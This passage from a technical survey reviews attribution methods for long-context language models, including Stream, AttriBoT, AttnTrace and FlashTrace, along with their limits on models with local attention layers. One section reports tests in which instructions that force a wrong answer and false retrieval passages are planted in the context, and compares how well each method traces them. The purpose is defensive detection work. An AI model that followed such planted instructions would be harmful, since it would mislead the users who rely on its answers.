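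This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to understand the original model, because about half of the heads in the sparse circuit would be the wrong place to look. The sparse circuit can still suggest hypotheses, but a researcher would have to test them by patching the same heads in the original. The limitation doesn't apply if a developer deploys the sparse model itself. The training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on one high-end GPU.

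### Pruning connections while the model runs

In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) leave the weights unchanged and search for the attention connections the model needs to process a given text. They start from the problem of storing attention patterns in memory. At 100,000 tokens and two bytes per number, one head's full pattern takes 20 GB, and full patterns for all 272 heads of Gemma 3 4B would take 5.4 TB. Most of those heads are local, so storing only the entries within their attention windows would reduce the total to about 0.85 TB, nearly all of it for the five global layers.

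Stream never computes the full pattern. It divides the text into blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and finds the $k$ most relevant earlier blocks for each block of queries:

1. Divide the text into $k$ equal stretches.
2. Split each stretch in half and score each half by its largest query-key product, looking only at one block in that half.
3. Keep the $k$ best halves and repeat until each one is a single block.

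The time this takes grows as $n \log n$ and the memory as $n$. The software then searches for the smallest $k$ at which the model, restricted to the selected blocks, still generates the same next two tokens.

In a small reasoning model based on Qwen, this removed 97% to 99% of the connections in reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. In Gemma 3 1B, it removed 90% to 96% of the connections in needle-in-a-haystack tests of up to 20,000 tokens, and the connection to the needle remained visible.

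Gemma's percentages are hard to interpret because some of its layers are local, and Rosser and colleagues don't report these separately from the global ones. In a local layer with a 512-token window, the mask alone excludes about 95% of the causal connections at 20,000 tokens. Removing 96% would therefore simplify a global layer substantially but a local layer hardly at all.

They also compared the connections at $k = 6$, where Gemma found the needle in a 1,000-token text, with those at $k = 3$, where it failed. The additional connections led from the needle to the output partly through blocks shortly after the needle, so the information seems to have travelled in steps. The local layers may have made these intermediate steps necessary for some heads, because the needle was about 500 tokens from the end, close to the limit of the window.

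The search can miss relevant text. If it keeps 12 blocks at 20,000 tokens, its first round scores stretches of about 830 tokens using 32 tokens from each. That round could drop a stretch whose needle lies outside those 32 tokens, and the software would then have to raise $k$ until the model recovered the answer. The smallest workable $k` therefore depends on how well the search works as well as on how much text the model needs. A fixed $k$ also discards a larger share of the blocks for later queries, because they have more blocks to choose from. In texts above 8,000 tokens, this made the model miss needles near the end.

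Rosser and colleagues do not claim that any individual connection has a causal effect. The connections that survive their pruning are together enough to reproduce two tokens, but many of them may do nothing. They also looked for heads through which later text attends strongly to a few earlier blocks, and their method picked different heads at different prompt lengths. The heads may change roles as the length changes, or the selection may become noisier.

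### Crediting passages by removing them

Many users don't need to know which heads produced an answer. They want to know which passage it came from, for example to check a claim or to find a malicious instruction. Leave-one-out attribution answers this directly by removing each passage in turn. If $R$ is the model's response, $Q$ the question and $C$ the context, the score of passage $s_i$ is

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

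With 100-token passages, a 10,000-token context takes 101 runs of the model, which process about a million tokens in total. A context of 100,000 tokens takes 1,001 runs and about 100 million tokens.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to speed this up. Removing a passage doesn't change the keys and values before it, so the software can reuse them. This should halve the computation, and in practice it made the process 1.6 times as fast. The software can also remove whole paragraphs first and then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. Finally, a smaller model from the same family can score the larger model's response. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, Llama 3.1 8B's scores correlated at 0.94 with the 70B model's, and even a 1B model's scores correlated at 0.88.

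Together, AttriBoT's methods made leave-one-out attribution more than 300 times as fast, and about 30 times as fast as generating the response. Its scores still matched the large model's better than those of earlier methods did. The longest contexts were complete research papers. Because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, it shares that method's mistakes.

### Redundant copies

Suppose a document states a fact twice, and the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 if the prompt includes at least one of the statements and 0.1 if it includes neither. Removing one copy leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero. Longer texts are more likely to contain such repetition. If the copies are in different paragraphs, AttriBoT's search by paragraph could discard both paragraphs before scoring any sentences.

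Shapley values solve this problem in principle. They average the effect of adding a passage over all possible sets of the other passages. In the example, the two copies together raise the log-probability by 2.2, so each gets 1.1. With five copies, each would get 0.44. An exact calculation for 100 passages would involve $2^{100}$ subsets, so researchers sample them, which still takes many runs of the model.

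Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, compared ten attribution methods on texts containing material planted to cause a wrong answer. In one test, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer into documents averaging 11,214 words, at five random places in each. In another, they added five false passages per question to a database, and the model read the 50 passages retrieved for each question. Each method selected five passages as most responsible for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of selected passages that were planted and the time per answer, for Llama 3.1 8B.

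| Method | Inserted instructions | Seconds | False passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 68% | 456 | 75% | 146 |
| Context-Cite | 72% | 411 | 74% | 170 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| Average attention | 77% | 2 | 75% | 1 |
| AT2 | 87% | 3 | 66% | 2 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

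Context-Cite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. TracLLM searches the context in steps and combines several removal-based scores. AT2 learns from training examples how much weight to give each head's attention.

In the first test, AttnTrace found 81% of the affected passages, and 99% of the passages it chose were correct. It could choose only five passages, but there were about six to find because an inserted instruction can span two. The most it could have found was therefore about 82%.

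The test is about the hardest possible for leave-one-out, because removing one copy of the planted instruction leaves four others. A document with a single planted instruction would suit leave-one-out much better. The test also favours the method that shows the model each passage alone, since any one copy is enough to produce the wrong answer. This method nearly matched TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, but it would fail if the answer depended on combining two passages, while leave-one-out would give both full credit. The choice between necessary and sufficient causes matters as much for passages as it does in activation patching.

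The figures also aren't comparable with AttriBoT's. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured how well their system reproduces leave-one-out, so even a version that reproduced it exactly would get only 17% in the first test.

### Sinks and divided attention

AttnTrace relies on attention weights, which take little compute to obtain because one run of the model produces them all. The simplest version averages the attention from the response to every token in a passage. Wang, Geng and colleagues identify two problems with this average and change the method to address them.

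Attention within a passage tends to gather on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over all tokens gives an important passage a low score. AttnTrace averages over only the $K$ tokens that receive the most attention. Attention sinks usually carry little content, but the researchers suspect that these tokens collect information from their sentences, in which case the model can get that information by attending to them.

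Averaging over top tokens would exaggerate the effect of an attention sink at the start of the text. AttnTrace places the instruction before the context, so this sink falls outside the passages it scores. If the context came first, the opening passage could get a high score just because it contained the sink. Methods that multiply the attention weight by the value vector are less vulnerable to this, because the value vector at the sink is usually small.

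The other problem is that redundant passages divide attention among themselves. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, none of them can get a weight above $1/m$. In an experiment that held text length constant, the highest weight on any planted token fell as the number of planted passages rose. AttnTrace therefore scores many random subsets of the passages and averages the scores. If each subset contained 40% of the passages, for example, only two of five copies would be present on average. This also shortens the context, so the remaining passages compete with fewer irrelevant tokens. But the scores then partly reflect how the model reads shorter contexts.

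### Reasoning that absorbs credit

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends directly on the last steps of the reasoning, and attribution often stops there. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a task in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a chain of variables through a text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth by attribution fell from 26% to under 10%. These percentages come from a single example and may not be typical.

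Their method, FlashTrace, addresses this by tracing the answer in two passes. It measures how much a contribution $z$ from a source token adds to a vector $y$ as

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $y$. Earlier methods do this for one output token at a time. FlashTrace first adds up the vectors of all the output tokens. A source token $j$ sends the same transformed value $v_j$ to every output token and only the attention weight differs, so

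$$\sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}\,v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}$$

for an output span $S$. The software can therefore process each source token once, however long the span is.

The first pass starts from the answer and divides the credit between the prompt and the reasoning. The second pass starts from the reasoning tokens, weighted by the credit they received. If the first pass assigns 10% to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second assigns half of that 90% to the prompt, the prompt receives a total of 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%.

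With a 100-token prompt and 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes. Because the prompt was so short, this test shows the benefit for long responses, not long documents. For questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9 seconds and the competing method took 13.

The main accuracy tests used 1,024 tokens. On a chain of ten variables, the tenth of tokens that FlashTrace ranked highest included 51% of the relevant tokens, compared with 17% for the next-best method. On questions with up to 4,096 tokens of context, removing FlashTrace's highest-ranked tokens also reduced the probability of the original output more than removing those of other methods. These results are encouraging, but coding agents use contexts much longer than 4,096 tokens.

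The second pass seems to contribute less than its purpose suggests. On a set of multi-step questions, the deletion score, for which lower is better, was 0.127 without it and 0.128 with it. A related score improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. Most of FlashTrace's advantage must therefore come from treating the output as a whole. The second pass may add little because the credit assigned to the reasoning is drawn about equally from all parts of the prompt. Without it, the prompt's total credit would then be wrong, but its passages would still be ranked correctly.

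Pan and colleagues report that the method works best when the evidence is in a few clear places. When many tokens each contribute a little, important ones can fall out of the top ranks, and punctuation or formatting can receive too much credit. The formula sets negative contributions to zero, so a passage that counted against the answer would look irrelevant. *DeltaTrace* (2026) proposes a method with signed scores for reasoning models, including models that mix attention with recurrent layers.

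*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), by other researchers, compares FlashTrace with other methods on questions about images. FlashTrace did slightly better than the method most similar to it on most measures. But on a set of visual puzzles, a much simpler method that multiplies attention from layer to layer scored 0.622 on a test of restoring important input, compared with 0.550 for FlashTrace.

### Models with local layers

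Almost none of this evidence comes from models with sliding windows.

| Method | Models tested | Local layers | Longest texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key attribution | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Unpublished | Short prompts |
| Sparse post-training | GPT-2, OLMo-7B, Llama 3.2 1B | None | 8,192 tokens |
| Stream | A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, Gemma 3 1B | In Gemma | 20,000 tokens |
| AttriBoT | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B | None in use | A research paper |
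| AttnTrace | Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and several closed models | None in use in the open models | 18,409 words on average |
| FlashTrace | Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B | None | 4,096 tokens for accuracy |

Some of the methods would probably need changes to work on Gemma. AttnTrace averages attention over all layers, but in Gemma 3 12B only 8 of the 48 layers can attend to distant text. If two passages got the same weight in every layer that can attend to them, one in the most recent 1,023 tokens would score six times as high as one further back. Averaging over the 8 global layers alone would remove this bias but miss anything the local layers contributed. AT2 might learn a similar correction, since it weights each head separately.

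Leave-one-out needs no access to attention, so it works the same way on any model. But replacing a passage with neutral text of the same length would be safer than deleting it, because deletion can bring other passages into range of the local layers.

When information travels beyond the attention window in several steps, the tokens that relay it can absorb credit, just as reasoning tokens do. FlashTrace's second pass traces credit back only from text the model generated, so a relaying token in the middle of a document would keep its credit, and FlashTrace would mark an unrelated passage as the source.

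Pan and colleagues suggest using passage attribution to find the relevant parts of a long text and then analysing the features there. This could make attribution graphs practical again. Under the same assumptions as before, a graph covering 300 relevant tokens would have 390,000 feature nodes instead of 13 million. The researcher should still run the model on the full text and restrict only the graph, because shortening the prompt would let local heads attend to passages that were out of their range in the original document.
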